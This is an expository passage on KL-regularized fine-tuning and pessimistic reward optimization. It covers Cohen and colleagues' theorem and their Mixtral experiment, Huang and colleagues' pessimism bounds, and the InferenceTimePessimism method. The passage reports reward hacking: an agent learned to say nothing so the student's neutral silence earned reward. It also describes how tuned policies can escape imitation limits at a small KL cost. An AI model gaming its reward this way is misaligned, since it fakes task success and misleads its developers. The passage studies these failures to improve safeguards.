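More training data should make the imitator's insults rarer, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it helps little in new situations. Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identently until some event first happens, then maximizes the learned reward. If the variant's program is k bits longer, it starts with at least 2^−k times the original's weight. Earlier data doesn't change this ratio, because the two make the same predictions until the event. Once the event happens, a tuned policy can maximize reward from then on with a total KL penalty of at most k bits, or about 0.7k nats.

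If both the reward and the event are simple to describe, k can be small. Data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. Because the theorem describes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, they also ran an experiment.

In one experiment, the language model Mixtral served as both the reference policy and the student in a chat. The agent played the teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The design of the agent's network kept its KL divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that,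 Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With the 10-nat limit, the agent did the same thing less reliably.

GPT-3.5, as judge, rated Mixtral's own teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral was trained on. The silences were no less frequent in longer chats with the same total budget, so a small divergence per token offers little reassurance if the total is large.

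The proposed alternative replaces the reference with the 2022 imitator, which asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. As long as it keeps the true hypothesis, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Each ratio Q/P is then at least as large when P is the imitator as when P is the demonstrator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator and never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

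This restores only a KL budget relative to the demonstrator. With a budget of 10 nats, an action the demonstrator takes one time in a million can still happen 76% of the time. The tuned policy must also be able to stop and ask for help, because sometimes no action has enough probability under all the hypotheses. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models together as an approximation, but are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

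### Pessimism where data are thin

The methods so far limit the policy's movement without asking where the learned reward is reliable. Pessimism takes this into account by lowering the estimated value of policies that favor answers the data rarely cover. Let C(π) be the average of π/P over the actions that policy π takes, where P is the reference policy. C is 1 for the reference itself, and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2. With ε again the root-mean-square reward error on the reference's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

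|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε · √C(π).

Now choose the policy for which Ĵ(π) − ε√C(π) is highest. This quantity is never above the policy's true value, so

J(chosen) ≥ Ĵ(chosen) − ε√C(chosen) ≥ Ĵ(reference) − ε ≥ J(reference) − 2ε.

The regret to the reference policy is therefore at most 2ε, however wide the search is. In the example of the rare action, the squared errors average about 1.004, so ε is 1.002. For the policy that always takes the rare action, C is a million and the low estimate is 2 − 1,002 = −1,000, so the pessimistic learner avoids that policy. The estimate happens to equal the policy's true value.

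The same proof shows that the learner's regret against any other policy π is at most 2ε√C(π). The learner can therefore do better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator gives good answers often enough. If ε is 0.01 and some excellent policy has C = 10, the learner comes within 0.064 of that policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on ε and C by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-n doesn't generally achieve this bound, because its regret can be of order ε^(2/3) even with the ideal n. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

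Their 2025 method, InferenceTimePessimism, applies this idea when a language model generates answers. It samples answers, uses their scores to set a threshold, and accepts a fresh answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting, rather than the number of samples, controls how strongly the method favors high scores. For a fixed setting, the guarantee holds for any sufficiently large number of samples. On GSM-8K, its accuracy didn't fall with more samples, unlike that of best-of-n.

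Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply pessimism during training instead. They add a penalty based on C to a popular method that learns directly from people's comparisons of answers. The added penalty makes large ratios much more expensive. If the reward range is ten times the penalty weight, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely, and under theirs about 11 times, up to constants. They prove that, with n comparisons, the regret to any policy π is at most of order

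V · e^(2R) · √(C(π) · log|Π| / n),

if the penalty weight suits π. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the range of the rewards that those policies imply. For the reference, C is 1, so the result is never much worse than the reference once there are enough comparisons. The number required may be enormous, because e^(2R) is already about 22,000 when R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the standard model of how people compare answers, under which people choose the better of two very unequal answers almost every time, so their choices say little about how large the difference is.

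When the reference is an imitator, the pessimistic guarantee on value is easier to combine with imitation bounds than best-of-n's guarantee on rare events, because the errors add instead of multiplying. The regret to the demonstrator is at most the imitator's regret plus 2ε. The bound requires ε to be the true error over everything the reference might do. Developers can estimate it by having people grade samples of the reference's answers, which is far easier than checking every policy an optimizer might find. But if the graded samples miss the one-in-a-million action, as 100,000 samples probably would, the penalty disappears and the optimizer takes that action every time.
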